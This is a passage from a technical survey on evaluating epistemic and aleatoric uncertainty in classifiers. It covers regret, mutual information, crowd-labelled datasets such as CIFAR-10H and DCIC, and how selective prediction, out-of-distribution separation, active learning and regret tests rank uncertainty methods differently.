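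The Bayes risk is the true aleatoric uncertainty, and the regret is the true epistemic uncertainty. Suppose many people label each of four photographs as "cat" or "dog", and the share of votes for each label is its true probability.

| Photograph | Votes for "cat" | Model's probability of "cat" | True risk (bits) | Bayes risk (bits) | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal, model unsure | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
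| Clear cat, model unsure | 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear cat, model fairly sure | 100% | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Blurred animal, model overconfident | 50% | 0.9 | 1.74 | 1 | 0.74 |

The top two photographs have the same true risk, so selective prediction gives no basis for rejecting one before the other. The blurred animal has a regret of 0 because the model cannot improve its prediction, while the clear cat has a regret of 1 bit because all of its risk is reducible. If the model gave the clear cat a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the risk for that photograph would fall to 0.86 bits, and selective prediction would reject the blurred animal first.

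Regret is also the most that a referral can reduce the expected loss. Suppose a doctor reads a referred scan as well as anyone could from the image, and the reading adds δ to the loss. Using the model's prediction has an expected loss of T, while referring the scan has an expected loss of A + δ. The hospital should therefore refer the scan when the regret, T − A, is greater than δ. Chow's rule gives a different answer because it assumes that abstaining has the same expected loss however ambiguous the scan is.

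The size of the regret depends on the loss. If 90% of the votes are for "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the regret is 0.42 bits under the logarithmic loss. The regret is zero under a loss that counts only wrong labels, because the model already predicts the most common label. For guesses of a person's age, the loss can be the absolute error in years. If five people guess 30, 31, 33, 35 and 40, the best single prediction is the median, 33, with an average error of 2.8 years. A model that predicts 35 has an average error of 3.2 years and a regret of 0.4 years.

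### Mutual information as expected regret

A model cannot calculate its own regret, since it does not know p. A Bayesian model can calculate what its regret would be if each of its candidate predictions were the true one, and then take the average. Let the candidates be p₁ to p_M, all equally plausible, with average p̄. If candidate m is right, the regret of predicting p̄ is Σ pₘₖ log₂ (pₘₖ / p̄ₖ), summed over the labels k. Averaging over the candidates gives

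expected regret = H(p̄) − average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M)

which is the mutual information. For two models that give the first label 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a regret of 0.53 bits whichever model is right, the same as their mutual information.

Franc and Paplhám proved that this average is the right score for deciding when to abstain. If abstaining incurs a loss of δ and predicting incurs a loss equal to the regret, the best rule is to abstain when the expected regret is greater than δ and otherwise make the usual Bayesian prediction. With squared error, the expected regret is the variance of the candidates' means, another common epistemic score. The theorem therefore justifies both scores without relying on unfamiliar data or active learning.

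Franc and Paplhám tested the rule on regression problems made from random cubic curves with noise, averaging over 3,000 trials. The epistemic score gave the lowest regret on accepted inputs at every training set size. Total uncertainty did almost as well with few examples, when most of it was epistemic, but with many examples it did no better than an aleatoric score. The model was given the correct type of curve, the correct prior and the exact noise level. The experiment confirms the theory but provides little evidence about neural networks, whose posteriors are approximate and may not include the true probabilities.

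### The regret-coverage curve

Paplhám and colleagues score an epistemic estimate with a regret-coverage curve, which is a risk-coverage curve that uses regret instead of the loss. They normalize the area under it the same way as AURC, so 0 is the score of the best possible order and 1 is the average score of a random order.

For the four photographs, the best order has an area of 0.21 and a random order 0.47. Sorting them by their true risk, with the tie broken at random, gives 0.33, or 0.47 after normalization. So even a perfect estimate of total uncertainty removes only about half of the avoidable area.

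Like normalized AURC, the normalized area can make a poor predictor look good. In the benchmark on CIFAR-10 photographs, an evidential network had the best normalized area of 14 methods, 0.15, compared with 0.48 for a deep ensemble. It ranked its regret well but had far more regret than the ensemble, and its unnormalized area was the worst, at 1.17 bits compared with the ensemble's 0.20.

### Where the repeated labels come from

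The CIFAR-10 labels come from CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They paid 2,571 people $1.50 each to sort 200 small photographs apiece into the ten classes. After excluding 14 people who failed checks with obvious images, they had 511,400 labels for the 10,000 test images. The payments came to about $3,900, and labels from doctors would cost far more.

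Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) assembled the DCIC datasets in *Is one annotation enough?*. Paplhám and colleagues used eight of these, along with CIFAR-10H and the face photographs of APPA-REAL. The table describes the nine datasets with class labels. Its last two columns give medians over the methods, and the final column is the rank correlation between true risk and regret across the test images. The networks behind these two columns were trained on all the votes, except for CIFAR-10H, where they were trained on one label per image.

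| Dataset | Images | Labels per image | Votes that match the majority | Regret as a share of true risk | Correlation of risk and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | 51 | 95% | 69% | 0.99 |
| Plankton | 12,280 | 24 | 93% | 54% | 0.97 |
| Treeversity#1 | 9,489 | 15 | 89% | 56% | 0.90 |
| Benthic | 4,867 | 4.5 | 83% | 62% | 0.87 |
| Turkey | 8,040 | 15 | 92% | 52% | 0.86 |
| MiceBone | 7,240 | 15 | 85% | 37% | 0.76 |
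| Treeversity#6 | 9,826 | 35 | 67% | 23% | 0.52 |
| Pig | 10,237 | 7 | 65% | 34% | 0.50 |
| QualityMRI | 310 | 100 | 72% | 5% | 0.12 |

On CIFAR-10H, sorting by risk and sorting by regret give almost the same order, so the regret test adds little to selective prediction. One reason is that people rarely disagree about these images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that more than 80% of them have a label uncertainty score below 0.1. When everyone agrees on a label, the Bayes risk is zero and the regret equals the risk. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree, so sharper photographs would probably be even less useful for this test.

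Training on one label per image makes the problem worse. On Treeversity#6, the correlation between risk and regret is 0.95 for networks trained on the majority label and 0.52 for networks trained on all the votes. A single label gives a network no information about ambiguity, so the network becomes overconfident on ambiguous images, which then have high Bayes risk and high regret. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement, and attributes the models' failure to reflect ambiguity to single-label training.

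### Aleatoric scores can find regret too

A method's epistemic estimate should locate regret better than its aleatoric estimate, but on CIFAR-10H under the logarithmic loss, the aleatoric estimate had the lower (better) normalized area for 13 of the 14 methods. The table gives four examples, along with results for a loss that counts only wrong labels.

| Method | Epistemic, logarithmic loss | Aleatoric, logarithmic loss | Epistemic, wrong labels | Aleatoric, wrong labels |
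|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.184 | 0.130 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.347 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, half the units off | 0.557 | 0.517 | 0.726 | 0.115 |

This is partly because the true Bayes risk and the regret have a rank correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H under the logarithmic loss, so a score that measured only how ambiguous each image is would also pick out images that account for much of the regret. This explanation is weaker when the loss counts wrong labels, because the correlation is then only 0.22. Under that loss, the ensemble's epistemic score is zero whenever all the members agree on the most probable label, so it cannot rank those images, but the aleatoric estimate still can.

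The aleatoric estimates may also include some epistemic uncertainty. The position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) demonstrates this with a deep ensemble trained on a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and slowly on the right. Regularization made all the members miss the quick oscillations in the same way. Their predictions agreed, so the epistemic estimate stayed low. Each member fitted its errors as noise, which raised the aleatoric estimate. If the same happens on photographs, the aleatoric score will be good at finding reducible error.

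### One family of selectors

A hospital might have to keep its average risk on accepted scans below r and its average regret below γ, and want the highest coverage that satisfies both limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best selector accepts an input x when

(1 − λ) A(x) + λ E(x) ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some weight λ between ½ and 1.

The idea of the proof is to put a price on each limit. Let C(x) be the probability of accepting x. Keeping the average risk of accepted inputs below r is equivalent to keeping the average of C(x)(T(x) − r) over all inputs below zero, and the same holds for regret and γ. Let the prices of the two limits be u and v, neither of them negative. Accepting x adds 1 unit of coverage and costs u(T(x) − r) + v(E(x) − γ), so it is worthwhile when the cost is at most 1. Replacing T with A + E gives

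u A(x) + (u + v) E(x) ≤ 1 + u r + v γ

Dividing both sides by 2u + v makes the weights add up to 1, with λ = (u + v) / (2u + v).

If only the limit on risk matters, v is 0 and λ is ½. The selector then uses half the true risk, which gives the same order as ordinary selective prediction. If only the limit on regret matters, u is 0 and λ is 1, which is the regret test. Selective prediction and the regret test are therefore the two extremes of one family of selectors. Risk includes A and E equally and regret includes only E, so the weight on E is never smaller than the weight on A, and a purely aleatoric selector is never the general solution.

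The model was unsure about both the blurred animal and the clear cat, which have scores of 1 − λ and λ respectively. The scores are equal at λ = ½, and the selector rejects the clear cat first when λ is larger. The same family also contains the best selectors when the hospital fixes the coverage and minimizes either risk or regret. The theorem assumes that almost no inputs have a score exactly at the threshold. This assumption can fail when the loss counts only wrong labels, because many inputs then have zero regret.

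### The Pareto gap

The best selectors in this family form a Pareto-optimal surface of coverage, risk and regret, where no selector can improve one of the three without making another worse. A method that estimated A and E accurately could reach any point on the surface by changing the weights on the two estimates.

The Pareto gap measures how far a method falls short of the optimal surface. For each point on that surface, Paplhám and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest combination the method can achieve with any weighted sum of its estimates, counting only the respects in which the method is worse. They average these distances and divide by the result for a random order, so 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random. They choose the weights on the test images, so the gap is a best case that a user could not count on.

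Comparing the weighted sum with the method's best single score (its epistemic, aleatoric or total estimate) can show whether the epistemic and aleatoric estimates measure different things. If they do, combining them should bring the method much closer to the surface. On most of the datasets this comparison is uninformative, because risk and regret order the images so similarly that one perfect score would be nearly optimal everywhere.

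The orders clearly differ and the results are stable enough to interpret on two datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6. Combining the estimates narrowed the gap by a median of only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6, leaving median gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. The best result on Treeversity#6 came from BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that uses less compute because its members share most of their weights. Combining its estimates narrowed the gap by 22%, to 0.19. So a typical method's two estimates contain little separate information that helps with these decisions, though there are exceptions.

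The result on QualityMRI looks different, with a median improvement of 38%, but this could be due to chance because it comes from choosing the best of several hundred weightings on test sets of only about 62 images. With so few images and regret at only 5% of the risk, there is little basis for ranking the methods. When Paplhám and colleagues repeated the regret test with different random seeds, the order of the methods on this dataset was essentially unrelated from one run to the next.

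The Pareto gap is a better test of separation than the correlation between a method's two estimates. The true components are strongly correlated on CIFAR-10H, so accurate estimates of them would be too, although Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues had treated a high correlation as a sign of failure in 2024.

### Votes and true probabilities

All of these measurements treat the share of votes for a label as its true probability. With few votes, chance alone creates errors. Suppose people overall are split 50/50 on an image, and the model correctly predicts 0.5. Four voters have a one in eight chance of all agreeing, in which case the model's measured regret is 1 bit. Its average measured regret would be 0.22 bits with four votes, 0.11 with seven and about 0.01 with fifty.

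Chance in the votes matters for Benthic, with 4.5 labels per image, and for Pig, with seven. Even a method that knew the true probabilities would have a Pareto gap on Pig, because it could not predict the actual votes. The result on Treeversity#6, with 35 labels per image, is therefore stronger evidence against current methods. Chance also affects only images on which people can disagree, so it makes a model's reducible error on ambiguous images look larger than it is.

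More votes would not remove the other errors. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats labeling as a measurement to which unreliable or unsure annotators add noise, on top of any real ambiguity. Schmarje and colleagues say they often do not distinguish mistakes from ambiguity in their datasets. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a study of text labels, found evidence that some items are harder to judge. But when it compared annotators' labels with their own later assessments instead of a shared answer, most of the disagreement reflected stable habits of individual annotators. So a different group of people could give different "true" probabilities for the same items.

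Votes can also hide uncertainty. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that people normally give one definite answer even if the true label is a distribution. If everyone who sees a photograph thinks it is 60% likely to be a cat, they may all answer "cat". A model that predicts 0.6 then has a regret of 0.74 bits, although its estimate matches every annotator's. In medicine, there is often a fact that the votes do not settle. For example, ten doctors may see no fracture on a scan of a broken wrist.

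Another mismatch in CIFAR-10H is that the networks learn from the original CIFAR-10 labels but are scored against the annotators' votes. Schmarje and colleagues show an image labeled "cat" that only 4% of annotators called a cat. A network that reproduced the original label perfectly would have large regret on this image, and more labels from the original source would not reduce that regret.

Still, good evidence shows that votes contain information about label probabilities. Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on CIFAR-10H with either the votes or the original labels, then tested them on other images with ordinary labels. Training on the votes raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less similar photographs. Average logarithmic loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5 and from 2.9 to 1.8, respectively. They also found that the benefit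 came from imitating human uncertainty, not just from spreading probability over several labels. Votes are therefore a reasonable reference for everyday photographs, but less so where experts tend to make the same mistakes.

### Error that more data would not remove

Regret compares the model with the best possible predictor, not with the best its design allows. It therefore includes error from an unsuitable type of model and from imperfect training, as well as from too little data. Paplhám and colleagues call the total "operational epistemic uncertainty" and do not separate its parts.

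The total is the right quantity for a hospital deciding whether to refer a scan to a doctor, because the doctor could avoid the error whatever caused it. The total fits less well if epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that more data would remove. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on 45,000 labels had a mean regret of 0.48 bits, about half that of the networks trained on 10,000 randomly chosen labels with a different procedure. More data probably accounts for much of the difference, but nobody has measured how much of the remaining 0.48 bits more data could remove.

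A method can do badly on the regret test because of errors that its estimate leaves out by design, even if it measures the rest accurately. Jiménez and colleagues argue that ensembles and Bayesian methods cannot include systematic bias in their epistemic estimates, since they would need the true probabilities to detect it. Many methods also miss part of the variation between models. For instance, an ensemble whose members are all trained on the same data captures the effect of random starting weights but not the effect of a different training sample.

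## Whether the tests agree on which method is best

Several groups have each run a fixed set of methods through several tests. Selective prediction and the regret test usually rank methods in a similar order, but neither agrees much with separation or active learning. This suggests that the tests don't all measure the same thing.

### The first broad comparisons

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet and 19 on CIFAR-10, using 13 tasks. On ImageNet, every method started from the same pretrained network. Many methods produce a set of predictions that can be turned into one score in several ways, so the researchers tried up to 14 ways and reported the best.

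The Mahalanobis detector was the best method at separating ImageNet photographs from artificially corrupted copies, but it did badly at selective prediction. It measures how far an image's internal features are from the typical features of the training classes. In the separation test, it had an unfair advantage because its training had used corruptions of the same kind and strength, and its lead disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger. In selective prediction, it was the only method whose average accuracy across all coverages was not above 91%.

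The best method also differed between closely related tasks. Evidential networks ranked their own errors best, but they made more errors, so they lost their lead when the task measured accuracy on the accepted images. Two methods ranked errors no better than an ordinary network did, but were much better calibrated. Performance on most tasks was correlated to some extent across methods, except for separation.

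The rankings also differed between datasets. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On nine of the 13 tasks, the correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings was 0.5 or less. The group also used a different network design for each dataset, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the same test can rank methods differently on different datasets, which makes a low correlation between two tests on one dataset less surprising.

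Mucsányi and colleagues also asked whether a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates differ. On ImageNet, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that produce both. Some correlation is unavoidable on datasets where the true components are correlated, but the 2024 study estimated it at no more than 0.45 on ImageNet. If the two estimates rank images almost identically, swapping one for the other will barely change the result of any test.

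In *VALUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for segmentation, in which a model labels every point of an image. They tested five kinds of model on lung nodules in CT scans and on street scenes. The unfamiliar data included malignant nodules for models trained on benign ones, and real street scenes for models trained on scenes from a video game.

For most tasks, the best type of uncertainty was the one that theory recommends. Epistemic scores were above average at separation on every dataset, aleatoric scores were best at predicting where annotators disagreed, and total uncertainty was best for calibration. For catching bad segmentations, the best type depended on the dataset. Epistemic scores did best on the lung scans, while aleatoric scores did best on the street scenes, where the group had randomly changed a third of the labels for some classes, which made ambiguity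 a major source of error.

No model was best at every task. Networks designed to generate several plausible segmentations best represented disagreement between annotators but did poorly at catching bad segmentations. An ensemble of five networks was the most consistent across tasks. Kahl and colleagues also had to combine the uncertainties of all the points in an image into one score, and on one lung dataset the way they combined them greatly affected separation for every model. A method's rank can therefore depend on this step, which is separate from how the method represents uncertainty.

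### Fourteen methods on CIFAR-10

Neither study measured regret. In 2026, Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods on CIFAR-10, using separation, active learning, selective prediction and regret. They used each method's epistemic score in every test, and they used the same trained networks in all but active learning, which requires retraining. The table shows the ranks of eight methods, and the last two columns use the logarithmic loss.

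| Method | Separation, near | Separation, far | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| DDU | 2 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| BatchEnsemble | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, half the units off | 7 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 9 | 13 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| SWAG | 11 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
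| NatPN | 14 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

DDU gives a high score to images whose internal features are rare in the training data. SWAG approximates the posterior from snapshots of the weights taken during training. NatPN is related to the evidential network. A researcher who looked only at separation would choose DDU or the deep ensemble and reject SWAG, even though SWAG came second on regret.

The rank correlation summarizes such differences over all 14 methods. If d is the difference between a method's ranks on two tests and n is the number of methods, then

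rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n³ − n)

For near separation and regret, the squared differences add up to 374, so the correlation is 1 − 2,244/2,730, or 0.18. The correlation with regret is 0.04 for far separation, 0.18 for active learning, and 0.96 for selective prediction.

Even the small positive correlations depend largely on NatPN, which usually gives familiar images higher scores than unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar image scored higher in only 26% of pairs for the near dataset and 22% for the far ones. When the correlations with regret are recalculated from the published ranks without NatPN, they are −0.03 for near separation, −0.20 for far separation and 0.08 for active learning. The correlation for selective prediction barely changes, at 0.95. The tests therefore agree that NatPN performs poorly, but separation and regret show almost no agreement on how to rank the other 13 methods.

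Random variation in training doesn't explain the weak agreement between tests, because the rankings on each test were similar under two random seeds, with rank correlations of 0.93 for regret, 0.91 for separation and 0.89 for active learning. The small number of methods is a more serious limit. With only 14, a correlation below 0.53 can't be distinguished from zero at the 5% level, and the measured correlation of 0.18 between regret and separation is compatible with true values from roughly −0.4 to 0.6. The results rule out close agreement between these two tests but not moderate agreement.

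The regret test also ranks the methods differently when the loss changes. Its rankings under the logarithmic loss had a correlation of only 0.42 with those under the Brier loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. The correlation was 0.44 between the logarithmic loss and a loss that counts only wrong labels, and 0.25 between the Brier loss and the wrong-label loss. The evidential network ranked first under the logarithmic loss and thirteenth under the Brier loss. DDU ranked first under the wrong-label loss, and with that loss the correlation between regret and near separation rose to 0.53.

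How the regret curve is averaged can also affect how well the tests agree. When Paplhám and colleagues divided the regret on accepted inputs by the total number of inputs, as AUGRC does for errors, most rankings barely changed. Under the Brier loss, however, the correlation of regret with far separation rose from 0.22 to 0.53, and its correlation with active learning rose from 0.24 to 0.56.

### Other images and other labels

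The same group repeated the comparison with 15 methods on the DCIC datasets and 14 on the face photographs of APPA-REAL. The networks in the table learned from all the votes, except on CIFAR-10H. The DCIC column gives the median across the five datasets on which the regret ranking was stable enough to use.

| Pair of tests | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and near separation | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
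| Regret and far separation | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Far separation and active learning | 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.31 |
| Near and far separation | 0.92 | – | 0.74 |

On DCIC, the unfamiliar images came from the suite's other datasets, so a network trained on tree species might be shown plankton. DDU was the best of the 15 methods at separating these from familiar images, with an average AUROC of 0.921, but it was fourteenth on the regret test, with a normalized area of 0.949, where a random order would score 1. Mean-field variational inference was second on regret, although its AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance.

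The higher agreement on APPA-REAL may not mean that separation is a fair substitute for the regret test when the task is to estimate a person's age. The near dataset consists of drawings, dolls and animals that face-detection software had mistaken for human faces. No method separated these from real faces with an AUROC above 0.675, although a simple classifier given the same internal features and examples of both kinds reached 0.983. The agreement of 0.64 therefore comes from ranking methods that were all poor at separation.

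Agreement between the tests also depends on the training labels. When the models learned from one age per face instead of all the guesses, with the same photographs, internal features and methods, the correlation between regret and separation fell from 0.64 to 0.17 for the near dataset and from 0.47 to 0.02 for the far ones.

How well selective prediction and the regret test agree can also depend on the training labels. On Treeversity#6, the correlation between their rankings of the methods was 0.98 when the networks learned from majority labels, but only 0.25 when they learned from all the votes. After training on all the votes, most of the remaining risk comes from ambiguous images, which selective prediction rejects and the regret test does not.

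### One network against an ensemble

Hofman and colleagues found a similar reversal on ImageNet in their *probly* benchmark. Deep ensembles clearly beat an ordinary single network at far separation, but the single network was highly competitive at selective prediction.

The two tests used different scores, so this doesn't show that they disagree about the same score. Selective prediction used total uncertainty, which a single network can estimate well. Separation used epistemic uncertainty, and a single network has no disagreement between models to measure. The result still matters for choosing a method, because an ensemble may be worth the extra computation only if the system must flag unfamiliar images as well as abstain on likely errors.

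Evidential networks did badly on both ImageNet tests, which seems to contradict their first place in two columns of the CIFAR-10 table. The difference probably comes from how each benchmark treats accuracy. The ImageNet study measured average accuracy on accepted images, so less accurate classifiers scored lower. Paplhám and colleagues used normalized areas, which don't show the lower accuracy of their evidential network (90.3%, compared with 95.9% for the deep ensemble). Mucsányi and colleagues had also found that evidential networks ranked errors well but were less accurate overall.

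### Matching the measure to the loss

The results of these comparisons also depend on the formula that turns a method's predictions into an uncertainty score. In their work on proper scoring rules, Hofman and colleagues derived measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from each of three losses: the logarithmic loss, the Brier loss and the loss that counts wrong labels. Under the logarithmic loss, epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information. Under the Brier loss, it is the average squared distance between each model's probabilities and the ensemble's mean probabilities. Under the loss that counts wrong labels, it is the average difference between the probability each model gives its own most likely label and the probability it gives the ensemble's most likely label.

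The best version depended on the test. For selective prediction, the best measure of total uncertainty was the one derived from the same loss that the test used. For separation, mutual information was best on all three unfamiliar datasets and with all three ways of producing predictions, though the Brier version was only about 0.01 behind in AUROC. The version for wrong labels did badly with an ensemble and was about 0.13 behind with dropout, but it was only 0.04 behind with the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve to the posterior around the trained weights.

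Active learning reversed that order. Hofman and colleagues used dropout networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and several sets of medical images. On every dataset in their main results, choosing examples with the version for wrong labels gave the lowest test error. They suggest that a new label helps most when the models disagree about which label is correct.

Suppose two models give one of two possible labels probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6 for a first image, and 0.6 and 0.35 for a second. The mutual information is about 0.14 bits for the first image and 0.05 for the second, so it selects the first. But the models disagree about which label is more likely only for the second image. The version for wrong labels is therefore 0 for the first image and 0.1 for the second, so it selects the second.

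The CIFAR-10 results of Paplhám and colleagues support this only weakly. Of the nine methods for which mutual information and the version for wrong labels are different scores, seven had a larger accuracy area with the wrong-label version, but the biggest gain was 0.018 and most were below 0.01. The loss the score is based on may matter more for small dropout networks than for the larger networks in the CIFAR-10 runs.

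Hofman and colleagues conclude that no single uncertainty measure is best and that each application needs its own. Their evidence is strongest for selective prediction, where they have a proof. They have only experiments for separation and active learning, and they say the reasons for the differences need more study.

### Starting from the decision

One response to these results is that researchers should stop looking for a general measure of epistemic uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have had to cover too many different quantities. They start from a decision instead. Let z be the unknown outcome, a an action and ℓ(a, z) the loss if someone takes that action and the outcome is z. The uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that the model thinks any action can achieve:

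uncertainty = minimum over a of the average of ℓ(a, z)

The average is over the model's beliefs about z. If the action is to predict a number and the loss is squared error, this is the variance. If the action is to state a probability for each label and the loss is logarithmic, this is the entropy.

Entropy can be the wrong measure of uncertainty for a decision with unequal costs. Suppose an untreated fracture costs a hospital 9 units and an unnecessary cast costs 1, and we measure uncertainty by the lowest expected cost. For a scan with a 10% chance of a fracture, the expected cost is 0.9 with or without a cast, so the uncertainty is 0.9. For a scan with a 50% chance, a cast has an expected cost of 0.5, so the uncertainty is only 0.5. Entropy puts the scans in the opposite order, at 0.47 bits and 1 bit. But a second scan that settled the question would save the hospital more, on average,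 in the first case.

From this point of view, the disagreement between the tests is unsurprising. Abstaining, choosing labels and detecting scans of the wrong part of the body are different decisions, so different scores should work best for them.

The main difficulty is that people often don't know the loss. A company may release a classifier to hundreds of hospitals that weigh errors differently, and one hospital may use the same score for several purposes. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can be hard to specify, and mention using a generic or random one instead. But a generic loss brings back the all-purpose measure that their approach was meant to replace. Their definition also relies on the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong, so they insist on checking models against outside data. Researchers can therefore use the approach to choose a test, but they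 still need to run one.

### Treating regret as the target

A second response is to keep epistemic uncertainty as one quantity, equate it with regret, and treat the other tests as proxies. The best argument for this is that the mutual information and the variance of the models' predictions are already estimates of regret, so it is fair to test them against it. If a score does well at separation but badly on regret, something other than accurate estimation must explain its success at separation.

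This response is closer to the first than it seems, because it also depends on the decision. Bickford Smith and colleagues measure the gap between a model and a reference distribution by the regret, which is the extra loss from acting on the model's beliefs instead of the reference.

The dependence on the loss is also the best objection to treating regret as a single quantity. On CIFAR-10H, switching between the Brier and logarithmic losses can move a method from first to thirteenth. On the DCIC datasets, the rankings under these two losses had a median correlation of 0.79 for networks trained on all the votes, but only 0.40 for those trained on majority labels. Researchers who choose regret as the target therefore still have to specify a loss. Paplhám and colleagues, who interpret epistemic uncertainty as regret in their benchmark, accept much of this objection and recommend that researchers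 state which decision an estimate should support.

The regret test also needs repeated labels, which few datasets have. On most of the datasets that do, it ranks methods in nearly the same order as selective prediction, which needs only one label per input. For now, the regret test adds the most information beyond selective prediction on datasets such as Treeversity#6.

### Running as many tests as possible

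Kahl and colleagues take a third approach and ask researchers to evaluate each method on every relevant task. They argue that uncertainty methods are rarely designed for just one application, and that when each paper reports a single task, practitioners can't tell which method suits a different one. Mucsányi and colleagues also call for as broad a set of tasks as possible, although they think researchers should tailor each estimate to a precise task. Broad testing shows when a method succeeds only at specialized tasks, as the Mahalanobis detector does, even though its success would seem general from a single test. It also showed that ensembles are a safe choice for segmentation when the model's exact use is unknown.

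The weakness of combining the results to decide which method has the best epistemic uncertainty is that the answer depends on which tests are included. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble has an average rank of 3.0 over near separation, far separation, active learning and regret, ahead of the evidential network's 3.75. But near and far separation give almost the same ranking, so including both counts separation twice. Without near separation, the evidential network leads with an average rank of 3.3, compared with 3.7 for the ensemble.

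More tests also don't help if none of them measures the quantity of interest. Ten separation tests would agree closely with one another but still provide little evidence about regret. Broad testing is best for describing what a method can do, and its results are easiest to use when reported separately for each decision.

### Why the rankings differ

The tests disagree on which method is best, possibly because they measure different quantities, because current methods estimate a single quantity poorly, or because the underlying classifiers differ in quality.

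Differences between classifiers clearly affect how the tests rank the evidential networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.47 with far separation and −0.28 with regret, so more accurate networks tended to do better on the first and slightly worse on the second, which makes the two rankings differ more. But controlling for accuracy with a partial correlation raises the agreement between far separation and regret only from 0.04 to about 0.20. The unnormalized regret area, which rewards good predictions, has a correlation of only 0.10 with far separation. In the Shifts weather task, the best score also changed with the test, even though all the scores came from the same ensemble.

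Poor estimates are also part of the explanation. On the DCIC datasets, DDU's scores ranked examples by regret hardly better than chance, and NatPN's were often worse than chance. But poor estimates can't be the whole explanation, because even choosing examples by their true regret usually gave worse active learning results on those datasets than standard scores did.

Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem with a known curve, which removes both estimation error and differences between predictors. Each test's best score is exact in this problem, and each score was used to select 20% of the inputs. Of the inputs selected for selective prediction or regret, 26% were selected for both. For selective prediction and any of the other tests, the overlap was at most 1%. The tests therefore measure different quantities, at least in a problem designed with separate regions for noise, sparse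 data and rapid changes in the curve.

That example can't show how much of the disagreement on real images has the same cause. Two tests can have different ideal scores and still rank imperfect methods in the same order, as selective prediction and regret do on CIFAR-10H. A direct check would add increasing amounts of random error to the true regret of one fixed network and run every version through selective prediction and active learning. A test that ranked the versions from least to most error would be a usable proxy for regret, even if some other score could beat the true regret on it. The DCIC datasets already have the labels this requires. Separation would be harder to include, because an image from outside the listed classes has no true regret.
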